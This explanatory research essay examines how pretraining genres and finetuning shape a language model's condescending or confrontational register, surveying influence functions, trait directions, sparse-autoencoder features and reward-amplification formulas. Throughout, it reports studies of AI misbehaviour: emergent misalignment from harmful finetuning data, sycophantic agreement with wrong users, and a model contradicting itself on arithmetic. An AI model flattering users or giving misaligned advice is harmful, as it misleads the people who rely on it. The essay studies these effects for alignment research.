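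Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. With a dozen methods, several cut-offs and many ways to define a genre, an honest investigator could do the same by accident. It would be safer to make all of these choices before looking at any results, then publish the rankings from at least one method in each family.

If the rankings still disagree, retraining the model without each ranking's top documents can show which is more accurate, but this takes a lot of computation even for tiny models. Dai and colleagues used about 190 GPU-hours to score their sentences and 5,700 GPU-hours to train 275 models with 67 million parameters each.

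## Scoring training documents by a trait direction inside the model

Comparing two wordings of a reply removes much of the subject matter's effect on an influence score, but the score still depends on the words in those two replies, and condescension can take many other forms.

*Concept Influence* gives an example of how a single-reply query can go wrong. A model finetuned on extreme opinions advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon on the black market, and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. A search for what had made the model "evil" instead found examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

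### From replies to a direction

The alternative is to describe the trait by what happens inside the model. While a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. If condescending replies tend to produce different activations from plain ones, the average difference is a *trait direction*:

trait direction = average activation for replies with the trait − average activation for replies without it

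Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and that, in invented numbers, they averaged 3 and 1 for condescending replies and 1 and 2 for plain ones. Subtracting the plain averages from the condescending ones gives the direction (2, −1). To score another text, we multiply its two average activations by 2 and −1 and add the results. A mailing-list reply with average activations of 2 and 0 scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4, while a recipe with 1 and 3 scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Researchers usually scale the direction to length 1, which doesn't change the ranking.

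Averaging over many replies on different subjects should cancel out most of what is peculiar to each reply. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found directions for four traits this way, including impoliteness. They had Olmo 3 continue texts about a character called Alex, who was described as having either the trait or its opposite. Another model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended trait.

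The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. If the Linux kernel list made up 0.07% of that text, as in the rough estimate above, it supplied about 9 million of those tokens. So a model probably doesn't need a large amount of mailing-list text to represent rudeness. But the early directions were only roughly similar to the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would mean identical), so later text could have changed them considerably.

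Directions from the base model also worked in the finished assistant. A model needs some representation of rudeness to predict rude text, whether or not it ever writes rudely itself, so this result doesn't mean the assistant is rude.

### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

An investigator can also choose a direction from a list that a *sparse autoencoder* has produced. This is a second network, trained on the first model's activations. It learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

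activation ≈ strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + …

"Sparse" means most of the strengths are zero. One autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, but only 64 are active for any one token. To learn what a feature tracks, researchers read the passages that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a label. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found its features by searching Neuronpedia, an online database of such labels, for the word "sycophantic".

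This saves writing example replies, and it can reveal a trait nobody thought to look for. However, the list may have no feature for condescension, or may split it among several features. The labels can also be misleading. In the persona-feature study described below, a feature titled "Informal Expressive Register" has a description that mentions requests to adopt a persona or style, which is different from writing informally.

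### Checking the direction

Any two sets of texts have some average difference, so a direction needs testing before it is used to score documents. The usual test is *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. If the direction tracks condescension, adding it should make the replies more condescending, and subtracting it should make them less so.

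The two halves of the test, adding a direction and removing it, can give different results. When Yang and colleagues added a sycophancy direction to SmolLM3, the average sycophancy score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. In Olmo 3, adding the direction raised the score only from 27.2 to 28.0, but subtracting it lowered the score to 16.2. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding sycophancy directions reproduced most of the behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic model changed its behaviour by less than 7%. The model evidently had other ways of producing sycophancy, and documents that taught it those ways might get low scores.

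The trait direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three sycophancy directions and got the strongest steering from pairs in which the model stated its agreement or disagreement instead of only changing its answer. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) estimated a sarcasm direction by comparing sarcastic texts with literal image captions. That direction may partly reflect how captions differ from other writing, which would be a serious flaw in a study of genre.

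A direction could also track something that merely accompanies the trait. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) raises this concern about verbosity, politeness and positive tone. For condescension, the most likely confounds are rudeness, length and frequent use of "you".

### Three ways to score a document

The method called Concept Influence puts the trait direction into the influence formula from the previous section. In place of the query gradient, it uses a *trait gradient*, which describes how each parameter affects the strength of the trait direction while the model processes a test reply:

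concept influence = −(trait gradient × inverse Hessian × document gradient)

With the minus sign, which the published formula omits, a positive score means that training on the document strengthened the trait. The formula still needs a test reply, but only to measure how the parameters affect the trait in that reply, so the reply's exact wording should matter less.

*Projection difference* is a much cheaper approximation. It drops the Hessian and treats a parameter change as if it affected activations in the same way for every text. What remains is roughly how far the document would pull the model along the trait direction, compared with what the model would have written anyway:

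projection difference = trait score of the document's reply − trait score of the model's own reply to the same prompt

In the example above, the mailing-list reply scored 4. If the model's own reply to the same message scored 3, the difference would be 1, so training on the human reply should add little condescension.

The *vector filter* takes the least compute of these methods. It uses only the document's trait score and leaves out the model's own reply. It is also the easiest to apply to pretraining text, most of which has no prompt for the model to reply to. With a forum reply, the investigator can use the message it answers as the prompt, but an essay has no such message.

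| Method | Main work for each document | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Calculating a gradient | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Calculating a gradient | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Generating a reply and recording activations | 142 |
| Vector filter | Recording activations | 57 |

*Concept Influence* measured these times on a set of finetuning examples, and they don't include calculating the inverse Hessian. At these speeds, scoring all 3.9 billion of Olmo 3's pretraining documents would take about 7 years with the vector filter and 145 years with Concept Influence. Many machines could share the work, but a sample is enough for comparing genres.

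The vector filter, however, finds documents that score as condescending in the model's activations, whether or not training on them made the model condescending, so it doesn't measure influence. It is closer to the comparison of registers than to the gradient methods, but it uses the model's activations instead of counts of grammatical features.

### Filtering finetuning data

*Concept Influence* tested the scores by removing high-scoring examples and retraining. All of its main tests used finetuning data, so they don't show that the scores can trace a habit to its source in pretraining text.

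Most of them concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The study finetuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was bad. The study then measured how "evil" and how sycophantic the models became.

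Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence scores reduced these traits more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. The methods that need less compute often did about as well, and projection difference did best at reducing sycophancy in Qwen after training on opinions or medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths problems. An incorrect sum contains nothing overtly evil, so it gets a low trait score even if training on it makes the model worse. If some plain, factual text makes an assistant condescending, the vector filter would probably miss it for the same reason.

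The study also used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Finetuning a Qwen model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When the model was finetuned on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, it still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. The result is encouraging because the data wasn't built for the experiment, although there was very little harm to remove.

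*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a clear failure of a related method, which it used to score Olmo 3's preference pairs. In earlier work with that method, removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

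The pairs contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both replies did what the user asked. The sycophancy seems to have come from small differences, spread over the whole dataset, between the two models that wrote the better and worse replies. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so a filter that left 200,000 in place was unlikely to remove it. With the labels swapped, so that the less sycophantic model's replies counted as better, preference training lowered the rate of sycophancy from about 12% to 0.6%.

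*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem. The researchers added traits such as formality, overconfidence and conflict avoidance to 5% of a model's finetuning data, then tried to stop the model from learning them. For broad, diffuse traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than changing the reward or steering during training. An argumentative manner may well be diffuse too. If so, a list of the worst documents would be of little use to a developer who wanted to get rid of it.

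### Sarcasm and villainy in a million web pages

The most relevant work on pretraining text is Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues' *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They finetuned four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after finetuning on good advice in the same fields.

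They used sparse autoencoders to compare the activations of the harmful and harmless versions of each model on 44 prompts. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions were stronger in the harmful versions, while features for refusals and empathetic language were weaker. The researchers selected 126 features by reading their labels, and steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. These included a feature for sarcasm or parody in every model, and steering with that feature alone produced misaligned replies about 9% to 11% of the time.

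To see what text activates these features, Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from Dolma 3 as a proxy for the four models' pretraining data, which is secret. For each of 23 features, they calculated the average activation in each document and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

The top documents for the villain and domination features were concentrated in a few topics and included fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, dark role-play and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features responded to documents across many topics and genres that shared only irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some of these rhetorical features, no topic supplied more than 10% of the top documents. An even spread across the 24 topics would give each about 4%.

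Across all the features, many of the top documents were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that features involved in misalignment can arise from stylistic patterns spread across the web, not only from openly harmful text.

They then finetuned the corresponding model on each feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, as expected, and in eight it was among the 200 features that increased most. Finetuning an assistant on any raw web text could strengthen features that are common in web text, so repeating the test with random web pages would show how much of the increase is specific to the chosen documents.

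### When the documents didn't change behaviour

A stronger feature doesn't necessarily change what a model writes. Vetter and colleagues tested behaviour using documents for three features: a harmful persona, calls to collective action and abusive control. They selected the most suitable documents, had a language model write a question that each document could answer, and had GPT-4o mini remove web clutter while keeping the human writer's content and tone. For comparison, GPT-4o mini also wrote new questions and answers based on the documents.

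The table shows the results for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate tested.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text chosen by feature | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs based on chosen text | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random text | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

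The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent. The synthetic pairs changed the models' behaviour more and did less damage, even when the documents had been chosen using the other Gemma model's feature. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the content mattered as well as the format. Across the four comparisons Vetter and colleagues could make, the odds of a misaligned reply were 2.3 times as high with the chosen documents (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

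The experiment can't separate the effects of the question-and-answer format from those of the language model's phrasing, since the synthetic pairs had both. A direct test would use human-written answers to real questions. One possible interpretation, from Vetter and colleagues, is that finetuning attaches a persona the model has already learned to the role of assistant, and that synthetic pairs do this efficiently because they look like an assistant's replies.

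### What this implies for a claim about one genre

If condescension behaves like sarcasm, a model could learn to represent it from film reviews, political blogs, parenting advice and forum arguments, with no single genre supplying most of the examples. Removing the Linux kernel list would then leave nearly all of those examples. That would make it less likely that one small genre gave the model its ability to condescend.

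But an assistant also has to use that ability when answering questions, and a genre could matter more for this. Stack Overflow answers and mailing-list replies respond to somebody's message, like the synthetic pairs and unlike most blogs. A model could learn what mockery is from the whole web but learn from technical forums to use it when replying to programmers. The experiment doesn't test this, because none of the three features in its behavioural test was a sarcasm feature, and briefly finetuning a finished assistant on 1,000 documents is very different from pretraining a model on billions.

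The evidence about the web pages is also correlational. If a page strongly activates a sarcasm feature, the model processes it as sarcastic, but the model might have learned sarcasm from other text. The page may not even be in the model's training data, because Dolma 3 is only a proxy for that data.

Finally, Vetter and colleagues sampled the same number of documents from each of the 24 topics. This prevents common topics from dominating the lists, but the lists then don't show how much each topic contributes in a real training mix. Suppose politics and gardening each supply 50 of the top 1,000 documents. If the real mix contains five times as much text about politics as about gardening, it also contains about five times as many highly sarcastic documents about politics. The investigator would have to weight the results by each topic's true share, and would still lack results by genre because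 the classifier labels only topics.

### The nearest existing study and the missing one

Yang and colleagues ran a study close to the one needed to test the claim about forums, but they studied sycophancy and compared training stages instead of genres. They computed a sycophancy direction from 450 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair differed only in their letter, A or B, and one of them agreed with the user. They then used this direction to score samples of the training data. A score of zero is the average for all the sampled data of the same model family.

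| Model | Pretraining text | Example replies | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Olmo 3 | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 |
| Tülu 3 | −0.034 (proxy corpus) | +0.014 | +0.001 |

In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example replies. Yang and colleagues describe the scores as suggestive rather than causal, and there are two further reasons for caution. They scored only the assistant's turns in chat data but every token of the pretraining text, so the format could explain part of the gap, even after the same average is subtracted from every score. The highest-scoring datasets also tended to contain words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track cheerfulness.

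Nobody seems to have used a condescension direction to score documents labelled by genre. Olmo 3 would be a suitable model for this because its pretraining text is public.

To keep condescension separate from rudeness, the example replies should include every combination of the two. Here an experienced programmer has asked why a loop ends early:

| | Friendly | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| Condescending | "Don't worry, lots of beginners miss this! The range leaves out its last value." | "Even a beginner should know this. The range leaves out its last value." |
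| Not condescending | "Thanks for the clear example. The range leaves out its last value." | "Ugh, another loop bug. The range leaves out its last value." |

Subtracting the bottom row's average from the top row's should cancel out most of the rudeness. As with the paired replies, the investigator would need several hundred such sets. Scoring documents for the habits on Cohen's list would require a second direction, for unwarranted correction.

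The documents should be a random sample within each genre, labelled by both format and topic. The classifiers that Wettig and colleagues built could supply most of these labels, but mailing lists would need their own label. For forums and lists, the model should process the earlier message along with the reply, but only the reply's activations would count towards the score. At the speed reported above, the vector filter would score 10,000 passages of equal length from each of 24 formats in less than four hours.

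The study should report both the average score for each genre and the share of passages with very high scores. In Yang and colleagues' data for SmolLM3, example replies and preference data had the same average, but 6.8% of the preference data had extreme scores, compared with 3.2% of the example replies. A mailing list could similarly be neutral on average and still contain many more patronising messages than other genres.

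People would also have to label some passages from each genre without seeing the scores. A recipe that says "you should never skip this step" might activate the direction as strongly as a maintainer's scolding. If people found the recipe harmless, the same score would mean different things in the two genres, and ranking the genres by score would be misleading.

For the claim about programmers' forums, the most useful comparison is between replies on the same technical topics from mailing lists, Stack Overflow, blogs and general forums. If mailing-list replies scored no higher than the rest, the claim would be much less convincing. If they scored much higher, it would be worth retraining a model without them.

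## What finetuning does with registers learned in pretraining

Even if mailing-list replies scored far higher than other text for condescension, this would mainly show where a model could have learned the register. How often an assistant uses it depends on finetuning. Finetuning can *select* a register that the base model uses occasionally and make it the usual one. It can *suppress* a register, as it did with conflict in Olmo's story continuations. It can also *create* a habit that the base model rarely shows.

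Whether a habit counts as selected or created by finetuning depends partly on how many replies the investigator samples from the base model. A habit that occurs in one reply in 1,000 has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 replies, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a 95% chance in about 3,000.

### How a reward changes a rate

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually want replies that score well from a model that hasn't drifted too far from where it started. They therefore train it to maximise:

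average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the new model gives every reply the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This means that reward − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) must be the same for every reply. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation, which leads to:

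new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one rescales the results to add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who finetune language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the starting model's replies to some message are confrontational, that these score 1 point higher than the others, and that β is 0.25. Each confrontational reply then gains a factor of exp(1 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 54.6 over the others:

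(0.02 × 54.6) ÷ (0.02 × 54.6 + 0.98) ≈ 53%

The table shows what the same training does from other starting points, and what happens if confrontational replies score 1 point lower instead.

| Confrontational before | After, if they score 1 higher | After, if they score 1 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 53% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows that a reward of this kind can't create a reply that has zero probability in the starting model. The other rows show why the base model's rate is a poor guide to the assistant's. If a developer removed a genre that supplied half of the tendency, the starting rate would fall from 2% to 1%, but the finished model would still be confrontational 36% of the time.

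### What the formula assumes

In the example, rewards don't vary among the confrontational replies or among the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case, in which rewards vary within each group. A group's share grows if its average value of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher than the other group's, even if its average reward is lower.

For example, suppose all plain replies score 1. Most confrontational replies score 0, but one in ten finds a serious mistake and scores 2, so their average is 0.2. With a β of 1, the share of confrontational replies falls from 2% to 1.2%. With a β of 0.25, the few that score 2 get much more weight, and the share rises to 10%. A developer could therefore use a reward that disfavours confrontation on average and still get more of it by training harder, with a lower β.

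The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model is confrontational in 20% of its replies to one kind of message, which makes up a tenth of all messages, and is never confrontational otherwise. Its overall rate is also 2%, but the training in the first example would raise that to only 9%, and nearly all the confrontational replies would be to that same kind of message.

Most developers first train the base model on example replies, so the starting model usually isn't the base model itself. The formula also describes an ideal outcome that real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward learned from unlimited data and a model flexible enough to reach the optimum exactly.

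They checked whether the direction of the prediction holds in practice, using questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models, which developers train to predict which replies people will prefer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

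Next, they had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So the same reward can make a model more agreeable on some questions and more inclined to correct people on others. But the user was wrong on every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether these reward models also favour correcting users who are right.

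### One source's format takes over

The formula takes the starting rates as given, but those rates depend on pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, controlled both stages. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text mixed with three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format:

- TinyGSM, with solutions written as code by GPT-3.5
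- OpenMathInstruct1, with solutions written as code in a different layout by another model, Mixtral
- OpenMathInstruct2, with solutions in ordinary prose by Llama 3.1

They then applied reinforcement learning on primary-school maths questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on format, but the models settled on the format of a single collection and largely stopped using the others, usually within one pass through the questions.

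Finetuning didn't always favor the format that the base model used most. Before finetuning, one model with 150 million parameters wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Afterward, it used the TinyGSM format almost exclusively. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the number of times OpenMathInstruct1 appeared in pretraining. The new base model used the two formats in proportions similar to the first model's, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate than its OpenMathInstruct1 solutions. But finetuning now favored the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the finished model was less accurate than the first.

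Two base models used each format at similar rates, yet the same finetuning moved them in opposite directions. If registers behave the same way, a change in the pretraining mix could suddenly change an assistant's manner without noticeably changing its base model's. An investigator who compared the base models' confrontation rates would then wrongly conclude that finetuning alone was responsible.

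The formula doesn't predict such a complete takeover. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a very weak penalty, the ideal result would be the starting model's correct solutions in their original proportions. If TinyGSM solutions were right twice as often on every question, their share relative to the other code format would rise only from 31% to 47%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a likely explanation. A real model often can't represent the ideal mixture exactly, and when β is small, training tends to push it towards an ever narrower set of successful outputs. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty ten times stronger preserved some of the prose solutions, with about the same accuracy.

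The result also depended on model size and training method. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to choose prose, in one case even though prose had been the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM the most accurate. Repeatedly finetuning the base model on its own correct solutions shifted it only mildly towards one format. Small models are therefore a risky substitute for a large assistant, even when the training data is the same.

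Reinforcement learning also made details within a format more consistent. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM began to use the same type of quotation marks more consistently around the comment that opens each solution, although the type used has no effect on whether the answer is right.

### Can reinforcement learning produce something new?

Later experiments on mathematics and logic puzzles partly confirm this account. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) invented a form of arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols and taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve it by working forwards from the input, backwards from the result, or in either direction at random. Each direction suits one of two kinds of problem. After reinforcement learning on harder problems, the model that knew both strategies solved at least 95% of them, because it had learned when to use each. The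 models that knew only one levelled off at about 50–60%. None of the models developed a new strategy.

When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the training problems suitable for working forwards, the model worked forwards about 90% of the time. It was still matching its strategy to the problem, although the overall rate looks like a general preference. Likewise, an assistant trained mostly on code review might be more confrontational overall while its manner in other conversations stays the same. In *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, one format took over everywhere. User reports of quarrels in everyday chat more closely resemble the *Echo Chamber* pattern.

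*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) adds that finetuned models solve problems more consistently than their base models, but that the base models solve a wider range if they get enough attempts. The paper cites a finding that reinforcement learning can also amplify wrong approaches that the base model already favours.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a limit to the amplification account. They pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right letter. Solutions to the harder problems were too long for the space allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. The base model solved no problem at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

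The model had learned to merge several rules into one step. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then the model can reduce "bae" directly to "a". The pretraining text contained the separate rules but no merged ones. How well the model learned to merge them also depended on how the simple steps were arranged in the pretraining text.

Something similar could happen with tone. A reply that opens with reassurance, as in customer support, and then picks at the user's wording, as in a patch review, might not match any one genre well, so a search for documents that do both would find little even though pretraining had supplied both parts. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat a failed search as proof that finetuning created the whole style.

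Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with *rejection finetuning*, in which the model trains on its own successful attempts. Rejection finetuning copies everything in those attempts, including invalid or unhelpful steps. Their form of reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, and makes a feature more common only if it appears more often in the successes. Either method could make an argumentative manner common. Rejection finetuning would copy it from any good answer that contained it, while reinforcement learning would favour it if confrontational replies were right more often.

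Example replies written by people or other models can introduce habits too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed several such habits through the published stages of Tülu 3. Preference training and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened the habits, in ways the study couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them.

Apart from *Chunky Post-Training*, these experiments all used math problems or puzzles, whose solutions a program can mark as right or wrong. None of the experiments measured tone. A score for tone comes from people or another model, and it may reward directness only up to a point, so one register may not take over the way a single format did.

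### The assistant as a character

Counting rates treats a register as something training can increase or decrease separately. Another account treats it as part of a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, argues that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many different people and fictional characters, because predicting their words requires it. These include participants in web forums, whose personalities the model learns along with their writing styles. Finetuning then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes.

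On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and training on a reply should make the model more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain why finetuning on insecure code leads to emergent misalignment, since a person who slips security holes into a client's program probably has other bad intentions. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't develop.

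The account predicts that a model picks up habits of tone in groups. Training it to find small mistakes might make it more like a person who enjoys finding them, and who may also be condescending and want the last word, even if no example or reward encouraged either trait. The formula alone would predict only more of whatever scored well, plus anything that tends to accompany it in the starting model's replies to those prompts. OpenAI's creature words show that a habit can spread well beyond the personality whose reward encouraged it, though they are a verbal tic rather than a character trait.

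The account doesn't predict that the Assistant will be quarrelsome by default. Marks and colleagues cite research that places the Assistant close to helpful, professional human characters in the model's internal representations. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most developers specify a cheerful, helpful assistant that says nothing embarrassing and leave the model to work out who would talk like that. It suggests the result is someone who uses a "customer service voice" all the time. This fits the complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant's soothing phrases better than it fits Cohen's. For the model to infer a pedant instead, something in finetuning would have to count as evidence of pedantry.

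Marks and colleagues discuss a case that resembles unwarranted correction. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said it was true. They attribute the "No" to a strong bias towards giving that answer to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because the model treats them as trick questions. They think the case complicates their account, because few people contradict themselves in this way. Their best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one in which it says "No" to such questions and one in which it knows the answer.

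This flexibility is also a weakness, because one can imagine a character with almost any set of habits. The account is therefore most useful when it predicts habits before they are observed. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete it is.

The insecure-code result suggests a way to test the character account on tone. One could finetune two copies of a model on the same blunt corrections but with different prompts. In the first copy's prompts, the user asks for harsh criticism; in the second's, the user just shares an idea. The character account predicts that only the second copy will become more argumentative in unrelated conversations. If both became equally more argumentative, it would seem more likely that training had simply made blunt wording more common.

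### Training for warmth

The best evidence that changing a model's register can also change its other behaviour comes from an Oxford experiment on friendly chatbots. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. The warmer replies had more empathy, more validating language, more words like "we" and a more informal register. The researchers then finetuned five models on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

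| Question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Without additions | 7.4 |
| The user mentions being sad | 11.9 |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

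The damage was fairly selective. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and warm models refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but an increase of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that a system prompt asking for warmth had similar but smaller and less consistent effects on two models.

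Ibrahim and colleagues had expected this result because people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting others. A model that learned the two together in pretraining might therefore become more accommodating when it becomes warmer. The character account would predict the same. But the study didn't measure how often warmth and agreement occur together in the models' pretraining text, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Rewriting the replies to be warmer may also have removed some corrections, in which case the models learned to agree directly from the examples.

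The researchers also finetuned three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This shows that finetuning on rewritten replies doesn't by itself make a model less accurate.

This result doesn't show that the cold models were pleasant to argue with. Every belief that users stated in these tests was wrong, so a model that objected to everything would have done well. The tests also didn't count pointless caveats or refusals to concede. Running the cold models on conversations in which the user is right would be an inexpensive way to test whether a direct register leads to unwarranted correction.

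### Could training against sycophancy produce confrontation?

If a developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever a reply agrees with the user, and β is again 0.25, the formula multiplies the odds of disagreement over agreement by exp(0.5 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 7.4. The table uses invented starting rates to compare this with a penalty that applies only when the user is wrong.

| | Disagrees before training | After a penalty on all agreement | After a penalty only when the user is wrong |
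|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 5% | 28% | 5% |
| User is wrong | 50% | 88% | 88% |

When users are correct, the first version would raise more than five times as many objections as before. A test with only mistaken users would not show this increase.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty of the second kind. They calculate the smallest penalty that would keep a model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before reinforcement learning, but haven't tested it in training. To apply it, a developer has to know which users are wrong and detect agreement automatically, which is difficult when the agreement is implicit. If any labels were wrong, the penalty would again fall partly on replies that rightly agree.

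Ma and colleagues tested their method of training models to resist pressure on 16 combinations of model and dataset. It worked in 12, but in nine of those 12 the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of the two ways they presented it. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence helped, but still failed to improve both skills in seven of the 16 combinations.

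They found that the components that make a model give in to pressure overlap substantially with those that make it accept evidence, and that the directions for the two behaviours in its activations are positively aligned. This may be why reducing one behaviour tends to reduce the other. It could also explain a model's refusal to concede, even if forum arguments contributed nothing.

Instructions can also have side effects. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave three models questions along with a user's wrong belief, then added an instruction to avoid sycophancy. The instruction often reduced the number of wrong answers that matched the user's belief. But with reasoning switched off, two of the models, DeepSeek and Doubao, replaced about a fifth of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty. Hedging a correct answer resembles the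 needless caveats on Cohen's list, though it isn't confrontation.

The wording of such instructions may matter too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used two. One tells the model to "gently point that out" if something seems wrong, which is close to the phrasing that Cohen finds passive-aggressive. The other asks for "useful disagreement" and tells the model to point out flawed assumptions and missing evidence where relevant. The study used these only as prompts, but if a developer gave the second one to a model that scores replies during training, a reply that found a flaw, even a trivial one, might well score higher than one that simply agreed.

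This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiments measured the models' answers, not their tone, and a model can reject good evidence politely or accept it grudgingly. Anthropic's training against sycophancy also came just before the complaints about Opus 4.7, but other things changed in that version too, so the timing can't show whether the training caused the complaints.

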